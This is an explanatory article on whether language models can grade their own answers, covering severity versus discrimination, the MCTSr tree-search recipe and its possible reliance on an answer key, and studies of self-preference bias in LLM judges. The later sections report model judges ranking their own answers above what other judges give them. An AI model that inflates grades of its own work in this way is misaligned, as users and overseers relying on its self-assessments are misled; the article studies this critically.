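# Can language models grade their own answers? Strict scoring, capped scores and the reliability of self-reward

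## What it means for a model to score its own answers

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, writes text in response to an instruction. The instruction is usually to produce an answer, such as a proof, a piece of code or advice on a letter, but it can also be to grade one. In self-evaluation, a model grades an answer it produced itself. If that grade is used to decide something, such as which of several answers the user sees, it is called a self-score or self-reward. A language model that grades any work, its own or someone else's, is called a judge.

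Models often score their own answers too high. A model can write a wrong answer and then give it ten out of ten. People who build systems on these scores have responded by telling the model to grade harshly or forbidding it to give full marks. Whether that helps depends on what is wrong with the scores. They may be too high for all answers, or they may fail to rank right answers above wrong ones, and fixing the first problem may not fix the second.

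### What goes in and what comes out

A grading request contains the question, the answer, and an instruction on how to grade. Many systems send it as a fresh call to the model, with nothing to mark the answer as the model's own. Others combine answering and grading in a single response. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write a mathematical proof and an assessment of that proof together.

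The model replies in text, and a small program extracts the grade. The grade is often a number. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) had models rate their own solutions to contest mathematics problems from 1 to 10, where 10 meant certainly correct, 5 borderline and 1 certainly incorrect. Shao and colleagues used a coarser scale, in which 1 meant a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 a proof with sound logic but minor errors or gaps, and 0 a proof with a fatal flaw. The grade can also be a verdict. In *Variation in Verification*, by Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), the judge reasons in writing about a solution and then ends with "Correct" or "Incorrect". Setting a pass mark turns any numerical score into such a verdict.

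In the third format, the model chooses between two answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) notes that the number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of answers (16 answers make 120 pairs), while a judge that grades one answer at a time may miss a subtle difference between two.

A model that scores its own answers usually does so without seeing the correct answer. This is called reference-free grading. The alternative is to grade against ground truth, meaning a known correct answer or an exact test, such as running a program against unit tests.

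### Why anyone wants this

Grading an answer against ground truth is better than relying on any model's opinion, but ground truth tends to be missing when people use the model. Developers can test a model on exam questions with an answer key, but a user generally asks a question because they don't have the answer. Open-ended requests may have no single right answer, and Zheng and colleagues point out that human grading is slow and expensive.

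For some tasks, a system can do without a judge by sampling many answers and taking the most common one. Singh and colleagues note that this majority vote suits mathematics problems with a short final result that a program can match, but doesn't carry over to tasks without such a result. They add that even in mathematics it picks the wrong answer whenever most of the samples share a mistake. A judge that could recognise the one right solution among sixteen would still find the correct answer in that case. Proofs are even harder to grade, because a correct conclusion can follow from faulty reasoning and many theorems have no numerical result to match. Shao and colleagues give this as their reason for wanting models that verify their own work, especially on open problems, where nobody has a solution to compare with.

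A developer could train a separate model as the grader, but that requires labelled data and a second model to maintain. Reusing the model that wrote the answer avoids both.

### Four uses of a self-score

The simplest use of self-grading is best-of-N selection. The model writes N answers to the same question, with some randomness so that they differ, and grades each one. The system keeps the answer with the highest grade. Grading can only find a right answer if the model has already written one among the N.

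Tree search distributes its effort less evenly, keeping a tree of partial or complete answers and using their scores to decide which branch to work on next. *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the four phases of Monte Carlo tree search, the best-known variety. The algorithm selects a branch, favoring high average scores and few previous visits. It then has the model extend that branch, estimates how well the extension will turn out, and uses the estimate to update the score of every earlier point on the branch. One mistaken score can therefore misdirect the search for many rounds.

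In revision, the model grades its answer, writes down what is wrong with it, and tries again. The self-score often determines when the loop stops. For example, Shao and colleagues' model revised a proof until it gave the proof a perfect score or ran out of attempts. If a model gives itself perfect scores too freely, the loop ends with the first draft.

A score used in search affects only the problem being worked on, whereas a reward used in training changes the model's parameters and therefore its later answers. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress this difference in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*. Reinforcement learning gives each answer a reward and adjusts the model so that highly rewarded answers become more likely. Preference training uses pairs of answers and adjusts the model to favour the better one in each pair.

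In *Self-Refine* (2023), Madaan, Tandon and colleagues had one model write an answer, criticise it and revise it in a loop, without further training. In January 2024, Yuan, Pang and colleagues used self-scores to create training data in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. The model graded several of its own responses out of 5, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses formed a preference pair. In June 2024, *Accessing GPT-4 level Mathematical Olympiad Solutions via Monte Carlo Tree Self-refine* introduced MCTSr, a tree search in which the model scores its own complete answers under strict rules.

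### Severity and discrimination

Severity is how low or high a judge scores overall, regardless of how it ranks the answers. A teacher who starts taking two marks off every paper has become more severe but still ranks the class in the same order. Discrimination is how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Score inflation, the usual complaint about self-evaluation, is a problem of severity, because it means that scores or pass rates are higher than the true quality of the answers warrants.

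For pass/fail verdicts, two numbers describe a judge. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of right answers that it accepts, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Discrimination is then TPR − FPR, which statisticians call Youden's J. It equals 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have nothing to do with correctness. The pass rate, the share of all answers that the judge accepts, follows directly:

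pass rate = accuracy × TPR + (1 − accuracy) × FPR

Accuracy here is the true share of right answers. The first term counts right answers that pass, and the second counts wrong answers that pass. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) uses the same identity to compare judges.

Suppose a model has written 100 answers, of which 60 are right. A lenient judge has a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.65, while a harsh judge has a TPR of 0.60 and an FPR of 0.10. The last row of the table shows a third judge, which takes the lenient judge's verdicts and changes half of the passes to fails at random.

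| Judge | Right answers passed (of 60) | Wrong answers passed (of 40) | All passes | Share of passes that are right | TPR − FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 57 | 26 | 83 | 69% | 0.30 |
| Harsh | 36 | 4 | 40 | 90% | 0.50 |
| Lenient plus coin toss (average) | 28.5 | 13 | 41.5 | 69% | 0.15 |

The first two judges both get the model's accuracy wrong. One reports 83% and the other 40%, when the truth is 60%. But the harsh judge is the better choice for someone who needs an answer to rely on, since nine in ten of the answers it passes are right. It also rejected 24 right answers, which matters little unless right answers are hard to generate.

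The coin-toss judge shows that harshness alone does not explain the harsh judge's success. It is almost exactly as harsh, but its passes are no more trustworthy than the lenient judge's, because the coin rejects half of the correct answers the lenient judge passed and half of the wrong ones. An instruction to "be strict" might produce either kind of judge, and the pass rate alone does not show which.

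An accurate pass rate also doesn't mean that the verdicts are good. If the harsh judge grades a harder set of questions, on which only 20 of the 100 answers are right, the same two rates lead it to pass 12 right answers and 8 wrong ones. Its pass rate is then 20%, exactly the true accuracy, but two in five of its passes are wrong. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge tends to overstate low accuracy and understate high accuracy. The pass rate matches the true accuracy when that accuracy is FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR), which is 93% for the lenient judge and 20% for the harsh one.

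Errors of level are comparatively easy to repair. Solving the identity for accuracy gives

accuracy = (pass rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

and for the lenient judge (0.83 − 0.65) / 0.30 returns the true 0.60. The correction needs a sample of answers with known labels, from which to estimate the two rates, and it becomes unstable when discrimination is close to zero, because it then divides by a tiny number. Even when it works perfectly, it says nothing about which 57 of the 83 passes are the right ones. For best-of-N selection, that is the only thing worth knowing.

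The two rates also vary more than the example suggests. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured discrimination for two judges on exam questions in mathematics and biology and found values from 0.09 to 0.67. One of the judges, Mistral Large, scored 0.38 on biology answers by Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 on those by Gemma 3 12B. Zhou and colleagues found that judges recognise right answers more readily on easy problems and miss more errors when a stronger model made them. So a judge's record on other models' answers may not reliably predict how well it will grade its own.

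Language models can differ widely in how severely they grade and still rank answers about equally well. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 language models graded 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on a scale of 0 to 1000. The models had not written the essays, so this is evidence about judges in general. The most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores and the most severe 189 points below, yet the correlations with the human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56. The models with the highest and lowest correlations, Claude Opus 4.6 and Amazon's Nova Lite, were almost equally severe, averaging 147 and 148 points below the human scores.

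Nova Lite graded so severely that, at a cutoff of 600 points, 56% of all the essays failed under it but passed by the human score. Sunkavalli estimated the model's average offset from 100 human-graded essays. Adding it back to the model's scores cut that share to 10%, but another 16% of essays then passed when they should have failed. The same shift would not affect best-of-N selection, which depends only on the order of the scores, but it could greatly affect a revision loop that stops at a fixed score.

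Shifting every score by the same amount doesn't help when the scores are all equal. In one case that Singh and colleagues report, a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, wrote 16 programs for the same task and rated every one 10 out of 10. Subtracting two points from each score would have left them all tied at 8. The system picked the one correct program only because ties went to the first program on the list.

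### Is checking easier than answering?

All four uses rely on the intuition that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Zhou and colleagues call this verification asymmetry and illustrate it with factoring, where finding the prime factors of a large number is hard but confirming a proposed set takes only multiplication. If something similar holds for language models, a model could recognise good answers that it only sometimes writes, and its self-scores would contain information that its first attempt did not.

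The analogy is imperfect because multiplication is an exact test, while a model reading a proof has no such test. It has to follow the argument, which may take much the same knowledge as writing it. A model that misread the question when answering may misread it again when grading its own answer. *The Future of Facts* (2026) describes an implicit assumption in work on self-improvement, that models check answers better than they generate them. It cites research in which this assumption proves fragile when checkers are imperfect, and cases where models seem to generate better than they verify.

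It is safer to treat the intuition as a hypothesis and test it for each task and model. Even the simplest filter improves accuracy if a model's TPR on its own answers exceeds its FPR at all, because the answers it passes will then be right more often than its answers in general. Only measurement can show whether the gap is wide enough to justify the extra computation or to train on safely.

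## The strict-scoring recipe in Monte Carlo Tree Self-refine

*Accessing GPT-4 level Mathematical Olympiad Solutions via Monte Carlo Tree Self-refine*, by Di Zhang and four colleagues, introduces MCTSr, a tree search that combines several ways of making a model grade itself strictly. MCTSr prompts the model to grade harshly and never give full marks, lowers any score that is still near the top, and has the model score each answer repeatedly. It then combines the scores using a formula that gives extra weight to the lowest one. The paper reports large gains on mathematics benchmarks, but it is much less clear how much the self-scores contributed, partly because the team never tested the strict scoring separately and partly because the published code can stop the search when it reaches the correct answer.

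### One round of the search

In a program that plays Go, the points (or nodes) on a Monte Carlo tree are positions and the branches are moves. The classic method estimates how good a position is by playing the game out at random from there and recording who won. A mathematics problem has no such outcome unless someone supplies the answer. In MCTSr, each node is a complete attempt at the problem, each branch is an attempt to improve on it, and the model's own score replaces the result of the game.

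The tree starts from either the model's ordinary attempt or a dummy answer such as "I don't know the answer to this question." The dummy's stated purpose is to reduce overfitting, presumably the tendency of a model to stay close to its own first attempt when shown it.

Each round, called a rollout, has five steps:

1. The search picks one of the existing answers to work on.
2. The model criticises that answer.
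3. The model rewrites the answer in the light of the criticism, setting out its reasoning, a verification and a final result.
4. The model scores the rewrite from −100 to 100, and scores the answer it came from once more.
5. The search updates the value of the rewrite and of the answers above it in the tree.

Each rollout needs a critique, a rewrite and two scorings, so eight rollouts produce eight rewrites and take at least 32 calls to the model. The critique prompt labels the current answer "weak" whatever its quality, so the model is told to look for faults even in a correct solution.

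The search ends after a fixed number of rollouts, at a maximum depth, or when new answers stop improving or start to repeat. The paper also allows a stopping rule based on the probabilities the model assigns to its own words. The system then returns the answer with the highest value, though the paper also allows it to choose by "other conditions".

### Three constraints on the scores

Zhang's team constrained the scores because, they write, the model's scoring was otherwise "overly smooth", with too little distinction between answers to compare them. Their complaint was that the scores were too close together, not that they were too high. The paper gives no scores from before and after the change, so readers can't tell how smooth the original scores were or how far the constraints spread them out.

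The first constraint is in the prompt, which instructs the model to point out every flaw, deduct every possible point, and be "very harsh and mean in calculating grades, and never give full marks". The model has to write its analysis before it gives the score.

In full-score suppression, the program subtracts a constant from any score above 95 that the model returns despite the prompt. The prompt doesn't mention this deduction, so it gives the model no basis for adjusting for it.

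The last constraint is repeated sampling. The model grades the same answer several times. The search regrades an answer whenever it grades one of that answer's rewrites, so scores accumulate as the tree grows.

These measures don't address the complaint equally well. Asking the model to be harsh will spread the scores out only if it deducts more from bad answers than from good ones. The deduction from top scores affects only the very top of the scale, where it can also put a better answer below a slightly worse one. Repeated sampling has the clearest rationale, because averaging several noisy scores can reveal a small difference that a single score would hide, but it doesn't help with a mistake that the model overlooks every time.

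### Turning several scores into one value

MCTSr combines the scores of an answer *a* into a value called Q:

Q(a) = ½ × (lowest score + mean score)

In their 2026 survey, Wei and colleagues identify this mixture of minimum and average as the method's key innovation. The MCTSr team say it balances the worst case and the average, and is another remedy for smooth scores.

Suppose the deduction for scores above 95 is 5 points (the paper doesn't state the constant) and the model has graded two answers three times each.

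| Answer | Raw scores | Scores after the deduction | Raw mean | Lowest score | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80, 60, 96 | 80, 60, 91 | 78.7 | 60 | 68.5 |
| B | 75, 75, 75 | 75, 75, 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

For answer A, the mean after the deduction is 77, so Q = ½ × (60 + 77) = 68.5. B has the higher Q even though A has the higher raw mean, because A has a single score of 60. The deduction barely affects this result, since A's Q would still be only 69.3 without it.

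Whether that is the right decision depends on why the model gave the 60. It may have spotted a real error that it missed on the other two readings, in which case B is the safer choice. Or it may have misread a correct step, in which case the formula has rejected the better answer because of one bad reading. B's three identical scores don't prove that they are accurate, because a model can be consistently wrong about an answer. The formula relies on low outliers usually being informative. That is a reasonable hope for a judge that tends to miss errors, but the paper doesn't test it.

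The model's grading task also doesn't match the paper's definition of Q, which is the expected quality of further refining an answer. Under that definition, a flawed draft with a promising idea should score well, but the scoring prompt covers only flaws in the current answer.

### More scores, lower values

When the model grades an answer again, the lowest score can only stay the same or fall, while the mean doesn't tend to move in either direction. Q therefore drifts downwards as scores accumulate, even if neither the answer nor how the model tends to score it has changed.

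The table shows how large the effect can be on average for a hypothetical answer that the model scores 60, 70, 80 or 90 with equal probability each time.

| Number of scores | Mean | Lowest score | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| 2 | 75 | 68.8 | 71.9 |
| 4 | 75 | 63.8 | 69.4 |
| 8 | 75 | 61.0 | 68.0 |

The answer loses seven points because the model has scored it eight times and the scores differ. If the model gave it 75 every time, it would lose nothing. The formula therefore penalises inconsistent scores, and the penalty grows with the number of visits.

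This matters because the search regrades a parent each time it grades a child, so answers end up with different numbers of scores. An answer with two rewrites has at least three scores, which in this example brings its expected Q down to 70.3. A new rewrite of the same quality, with one score, has an expected Q of 75, so on average it looks almost five points better than the answer it came from.

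It's unclear how strong the effect was in practice, because the paper describes repeated sampling at every visit but elsewhere equates the number of visits with the number of scores, which suggests one score per visit. If answers received several scores at the first visit, the gap between old and new answers would be smaller. Giving every answer the same number of scores before comparing them would avoid the problem and keep the worst-case term.

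### Passing values up and choosing the next answer

After scoring a rewrite, MCTSr updates the answer it came from:

Q′(a) = ½ × (Q(a) + highest Q among the rewrites of a)

If B in the example above is a rewrite of A, A's value rises from 68.5 to ½ × (68.5 + 75) = 71.75. The method raises A's value because an answer that has already led to a good rewrite may lead to another. The update continues up the tree, so one high score can raise the values of a line of earlier answers.

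This offsets some of the reduction in older answers' values, but it also introduces an error. The highest of several noisy values is usually too high, because the search tends to pick a rewrite that happened to be scored generously. The two errors push the parent's value in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel.

To choose which answer to rewrite next, MCTSr considers every open answer in the tree, whereas most tree searches start at the top and walk down branch by branch. It does this on the grounds that the chance of improving an answer depends on the answer itself and not on how the model arrived at it. An answer closes when it has reached a set number of rewrites and at least one of them has a higher Q than it does. BrendanGraham14's independent implementation, *mcts-llm*, treats the two conditions as alternatives, so a single rewrite with a higher Q is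 enough to close an answer. The advantage of new rewrites matters more in that version, since a rewrite's lucky first score can end all further work on the original.

The search ranks the open answers by a quantity called UCT, short for "upper confidence bound applied to trees":

UCT(a) = Q(a) + c × √((ln N(parent of a) + 1) / (N(a) + ε))

N is the number of visits, c is a constant, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The term after Q(a) is a bonus for rarely visited answers, which keeps the search from focusing only on answers that scored well early. The usual formula, as given in Wei and colleagues' 2025 survey, has the same structure without the added 1 and the ε.

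The size of the bonus depends on c, and the MCTSr paper doesn't give its value. *LLaMA-Berry* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which describes a later system by the same lead author, uses 1.4, but with values between 0 and 1. On MCTSr's scale of −100 to 100, a c of 1.4 would do very little. If an answer had five visits and two rewrites, one scored once and the other four times, the first rewrite would get a bonus only about 1.1 points larger than the second's. In the example with scores from 60 to 90, the falling minimum takes 5.6 points off the second rewrite. With so small a c, the search would still favour less-visited answers, but mostly because of the falling minimum, a side effect of the scoring formula.

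### The results of 2024

The team tested MCTSr with LLaMA-3 8B, a small open model from Meta. They compared a single attempt, an attempt followed by one critique and rewrite, and searches of four and eight rollouts. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Benchmark | Problems | One attempt | One rewrite | 4 rollouts | 8 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 74.07 | 86.96 | 93.03 | 96.66 |
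| GSM-Hard | 1,319 | 25.47 | 33.36 | 39.88 | 45.49 |
| MATH | 5,000 | 24.36 | 35.74 | 47.14 | 58.24 |
| AIME | 933 | 2.36 | 4.39 | 7.50 | 11.79 |
| Math Odyssey | 389 | 17.22 | 30.33 | 40.10 | 49.36 |
| OlympiadBench | 1,275 | 1.25 | 3.06 | 5.25 | 7.76 |

GSM8K contains school word problems, and GSM-Hard is a harder version. MATH contains competition problems at five levels, and AIME is an American invitational exam with problems going back to 1983. The team included Math Odyssey because it came out in April 2024 and had little overlap with the model's training data.

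The title's reference to GPT-4 is based on a comparison with published scores for GPT-4 Turbo, which were 97.1% on GSM8K and 49.1% on Math Odyssey. On MATH, GPT-4 Turbo was still well ahead, at 73.4%. These scores are unremarkable for newer models, but the recipe is worth studying for its large gains over a single attempt. On the hardest level of MATH, it raised the share of problems solved from 7.10% to 34.06%.

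A search like this can beat a single attempt because it gives the model more chances, because the critiques may lead to better answers, or because the scores may guide the search well and pick a good answer at the end. The table can't separate these effects. The team ran no ablations, which are experiments that remove one component to see what it contributes. They didn't try a neutral prompt, leave out the deduction, use one score per answer or replace the scores with random numbers. They acknowledge that the work is preliminary and that the components need further comparison. Even if the reported results are accurate, they don't show that any of the three constraints helped.

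### Stopping at the right answer

The paper's stopping rules don't use the correct answer, but the accompanying code does. As trotsky1997 explains in the code's README, *MCTSr* (2024), a function named `check` stops the search early once it reaches the ground-truth answer. Users with enough computing power can disable the function, but trotsky1997 warns that the search will then take a long time.

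If the team produced the published figures this way, counting a problem as solved whenever the search stopped at a correct answer, the figures measure the share of problems for which at least one answer in the tree was right. This is usually called coverage or pass@N. The self-scores still influence which answers the model rewrites, but they aren't needed to identify the right answer, because the program uses the answer key for that. A model that gave its one correct solution the lowest score in the tree would still get credit for the problem.

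The effect is smaller if the program stops at the correct answer and then uses the self-scores to choose an answer from the tree. The answer key still helps, because stopping there prevents the model from later writing a wrong answer with a higher score.

Repeated attempts alone can raise coverage steeply. If a model has the same probability p of solving every problem in a benchmark, eight independent attempts will include a correct answer for 1 − (1 − p)⁸ of the problems. Real benchmarks mix easy and hard problems, which lowers this share, so the formula gives a ceiling. With the single-attempt results as p, the ceiling is 89% for MATH, 17% for AIME and 10% for OlympiadBench. MCTSr's results of 58%, 12% and 8% are all below it, as are its results on the other three benchmarks. The published results therefore don't rule out that eight independent attempts would have done as well, though they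 don't show it either.

Some details suggest that the team used the answer key in the experiments. According to the README, `check` "was used" to stop the search, and the dataset names in the instructions mostly combine the paper's benchmarks with "llama3-8b" and "mcts-8", which matches the paper's main setup. But this version of the README dates from months after the paper. SidU's *MCTSr*, a copy of the project that appears to preserve an earlier version, keeps the original instructions, which don't mention `check`, although the script already has "earlystopping" in its name. The name alone is weak evidence, because the paper uses "early stopping" for a search that has stopped improving.

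The paper and the README don't settle the question. Settling it would take either the code as it stood in June 2024, including the separate script that calculated accuracy, or the saved search trees. Until one of these is available, it seems sensible to treat the published numbers as possible coverage figures and not to cite them as evidence that a strict self-grader can find the right answer.

### What later work found

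*LLaMA-Berry* contains the closest thing to a follow-up experiment. Its main change is to replace MCTSr's self-scores with a separately trained model that compares answers in pairs. To measure the effect of that change, Zhang and colleagues also ran the search with self-evaluation as the reward, using LLaMA-3.1 8B, a slightly newer model than the one in the MCTSr paper.

On GSM8K, a single attempt solved 76.6% of the problems. Self-scored tree search solved 82.0% with eight rollouts and 81.4% with sixteen. Repeated critique and rewriting without a tree reached 78.9% and 78.2%. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, each method solved two.

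The tree search still helped on GSM8K, but by about 5 points, compared with nearly 23 in the earlier paper. The two experiments differ in model version and probably in other details, and it isn't clear whether the later self-evaluation kept all three constraints. The measure may also differ, because this experiment's figures for the full *LLaMA-Berry* system almost exactly match those for the answer its reward model picks, which suggests that they describe the chosen answer and not coverage. If so, the gap between 82% and 97% is roughly what one would expect if the earlier figure had relied on an answer key, though it doesn't prove that it did.

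The same paper reports that a simpler method, a majority vote over eight answers, does better than the self-scored search. With LLaMA-3.1 8B, the vote scores 89.8% on GSM8K, nearly eight points higher than the search, and solves four of the 30 AIME problems instead of two. It needs eight calls to the model and no grading.

There is a smaller discrepancy in the results for the method with one critique and one rewrite. With LLaMA-3 8B on GSM8K, the MCTSr paper reports 86.96% and *LLaMA-Berry* reports 75.7%. Different prompts may explain part of the gap, since the single-attempt figures differ too. Still, 86.96% would be surprisingly high for a single rewrite, because *LLaMA-Berry* reports only 84.7% for a majority vote over 128 answers from the same model. The MCTSr evaluation may have counted a problem as solved when either the first attempt or the rewrite was right, which would make its figure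 much less surprising. This is a guess, but it fits with the use of `check`.

When an answer key stops the search, extra rollouts can add correct answers but can't take any away, so the success rate should rise steadily. MCTSr's results do rise at every step on all six benchmarks. Searches that rely on their own estimates often improve less steadily. The self-scored search in *LLaMA-Berry* was flat between eight and sixteen rollouts. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues) found that a different design, modelled on the game-playing program AlphaZero, lost accuracy on GSM8K as its search budget grew. A good self-grader would also produce a steady rise, so this evidence is weaker than the comparison of accuracy levels.

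Bi, Han and colleagues (2024) reused MCTSr's trees in *Forest-of-Thought*, building several for each problem and combining their answers. On GSM8K, two trees with four rollouts each scored 3.2 points higher than one tree with eight. They attribute the gain to more varied answers. It also suggests that the self-scores didn't guide the longer search well enough to match the benefit of starting again with a second tree. In a comparison of ways to combine the trees, apparently on the same benchmark, a majority vote over two to five trees scored between 80% and 84%, again well short of 96.66%.

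None of this evidence isolates the effect of strict scoring. MC-NEST, a later related search method, kept the cap as a "reward limit" with a penalty for scores above it, and changed how the search picks the next answer. Comparing it with MCTSr can't show what the cap does, because both systems have one. BrendanGraham14 notes that his version hasn't been extensively evaluated, and SidU's instructions for running the code with GPT-4o-mini don't include accuracy figures.

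### A fair comparison

A fair test would compare the tree with independent attempts twice, once when both can use the answer key and once when neither can.

| Method | The answer key decides | The self-scores decide |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search with N rewrites | Is any answer in the tree right? | Is the answer with the highest value right? |
| N independent attempts | Is any attempt right? | Is the attempt with the highest score right? |

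Comparing the cells in the first column would show whether critiques and self-scores lead the model to right answers that it wouldn't reach by trying again. The second column is closer to ordinary use, where nobody has the key. If MCTSr's published figures relied on `check`, they compare the top left cell with a single attempt made without the key, which favors the search because it gets both extra attempts and the key.

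Comparing equal numbers of answers still favors the tree search, because each rollout takes at least four model calls. Eight rollouts should also be compared with 32 independent attempts, or however many use the same amount of computation. Where answers are short enough to match automatically, the comparison should also include a majority vote.

*ReMCTS* (2026), which applies tree search to programming, follows much of this approach. Its evaluation uses hidden tests only to grade the final program. In one baseline, the model writes eight independent programs and chooses among them using five tests it wrote itself rather than the hidden tests.

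Using ground truth during a search can be fair. Bi and colleagues also stop their search at a correct solution in the Game of 24, where the task is to combine four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. A user can check a solution with a calculator, so the same stopping rule would be available in real use. It wouldn't be available for an AIME problem unless the user already had the answer.

Testing the three constraints would take less work than any of this and wouldn't require a tree search. A researcher could collect a few hundred answers already known to be right or wrong, have the model grade them with and without each constraint, and check whether the constraint raises the scores of right answers relative to wrong ones.

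## Whether models rate their own answers too highly

Telling a model to grade harshly makes most sense if the model grades its own answers too generously. Recent comparisons of models' self-grades with an independent standard mostly find some inflation, but the amount depends on the model and the task, and some models grade themselves too low. Researchers disagree about how much of the inflation arises because the model wrote the answers, since a judge that can't tell good answers from bad ones will accept many wrong answers, whoever wrote them.

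Self-preference means that a judge rates its own output higher than that output deserves. The difficulty lies in establishing what the output deserves.

### Holding the answer fixed

A judge that usually prefers its own answers isn't necessarily biased, since its answers may be better. For example, if a panel of outside judges scores model A's answer 9 out of 10 and model B's answer to the same question 6, A agrees with the panel when it prefers its own answer.

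| Judge | A's answer | B's answer | Prefers its own? | Own score minus panel's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside panel | 9 | 6 | – | – |
| Model A | 9 | 6 | Yes | 0 |
| Model B | 9 | 8 | No | +2 |
| Model B, if more severe | 7 | 6 | No | 0 |

Counting preferences makes A look biased, although it agrees with the panel exactly, and B look fair, although it adds two points to its own answer. The solution is to compare the score a model gives its own answer with the scores other judges give that answer.

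Even that may not be enough, as the last row shows. B now scores each answer two points lower, so its score for its own answer matches the panel's. But it scores A's answer two points below the panel, so it still favours itself. A fair measure has to account for how severely the judge grades overall, for example by comparing ranks instead of scores.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 clinical questions from doctors. Each model then scored and ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote each one. The table shows four of the models.

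| Model | How often it ranks its own answer above a competitor's | Own score minus other judges' score (0–5 scale) | Places higher than other judges rank the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | +0.02 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | −0.75 | 2.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | +0.32 | 2.94 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 0.00 | 0.32 |

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The win rate in the first column is a poor measure of this gap. Claude Opus 5 almost always ranked its own answers first, but the other judges ranked them about second on average, so it could gain only about one place. Qwen's answers usually lost even when Qwen judged them, but it still ranked them slightly higher than the other judges did.

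GPT-5.6 Terra is a real case of the severe judge in the example. It scored its own answers three-quarters of a point lower than other judges did, but it scored competing models' answers even more harshly, so it ranked its own more than two places higher than the other judges did. Someone who saw only the scores it gave itself would conclude that it was too modest. The doctors' blind review is incomplete, so the study has no human standard yet. It shows how the judges differ, but not which of them is right.

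If a model scores all of its own answers too highly by the same amount, their ranking doesn't change, so best-of-N selection is unaffected, but comparisons with other models' answers are distorted. If the bonus is larger for wrong answers than for right ones, the scores also become worse at separating the two.

Researchers don't need a panel when the correct judgment is already known. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave 12 judges criteria that a program can check, such as "no commas" or a unit test for code. They divided each judge's false-positive rate on its own answers by its average false-positive rate on answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Using a ratio largely cancels out a judge's general leniency.

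On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, eight of the 12 judges had ratios clearly above 1. GPT-5's was 20, which is less serious than it sounds because GPT-5 was right in 97% of its verdicts and so accepted very few of other models' failures. A judge that passes 0.5% of other models' failures and 10% of its own would also have a ratio of 20. On IFEval, which tests whether answers follow simple instructions, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two were statistically significant.

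### Bias or uncertainty?

The modern debate began in 2024, when Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that models could recognise their own news summaries, and that those better at recognising them favoured them more strongly. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri attributed this bias to models preferring text that sounds familiar to them. Later researchers controlled for quality by looking only at questions where the judge's own answer was worse than its rival's.

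Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that this control isn't enough. The questions a model gets wrong tend to be hard for it, so when it judges answers to them, it may choose almost at random. If it picks its own wrong answer half the time, it looks strongly biased, but it might have picked a wrong answer from another source just as often.

They tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The competing, better answer stayed the same. Self-preference is then the difference between two probabilities:

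self-preference = P(votes for its own wrong answer) − P(votes for another model's wrong answer)

For example, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own wrong answer 35.5% of the time, only 0.3 percentage points more often than for the substitute. Across 37,448 comparisons, this control accounted for 89.6% of measured self-preference on average, and in half of the experiments the remainder wasn't statistically significant. The result reversed on one set of news articles from the 2024 study, where GPT-4 voted for its own inferior summary 49% of the time, about 18 percentage points less often than for another model's.

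Shared misconceptions don't seem to explain the difference between a judge's votes for its own answers and its votes for others'. A model may vote for its own wrong answer because of the same misconception that produced it, but the results were consistent when Roytburg and colleagues used only substitutes that made the same mistake as the judge.

Results varied widely around the average, however. On MMLU, Qwen2.5 72B still favoured its own wrong answers by 19 points after the control, and Llama 3.3 70B by 23. Larger models tended to keep more of their bias, which matters because all the models tested are now old. The average also includes judges that ended up biased against their own answers, but counting those as unbiased would lower the average only to roughly 85%.

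If a judge accepts a third of its own wrong answers, its self-scores are unreliable, even if it would accept a third of everyone else's wrong answers too. The remedy does change, because hiding who wrote an answer, or using a different judge of the same ability, won't help much if the problem is that the judge can't assess the answer.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tried to remove the influence of writing style by having models choose story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 ready-made sentences about characters, settings and events. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 ingredients. Each model then graded all 300 selections blind on a scale of 1 to 7.

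Seven of the ten models rated their own selections higher than those of other models. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. Chae and colleagues then adjusted for the quality of the selections and how harshly each judge scored, and left out two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. After these changes, average self-preference was 0.003 points.

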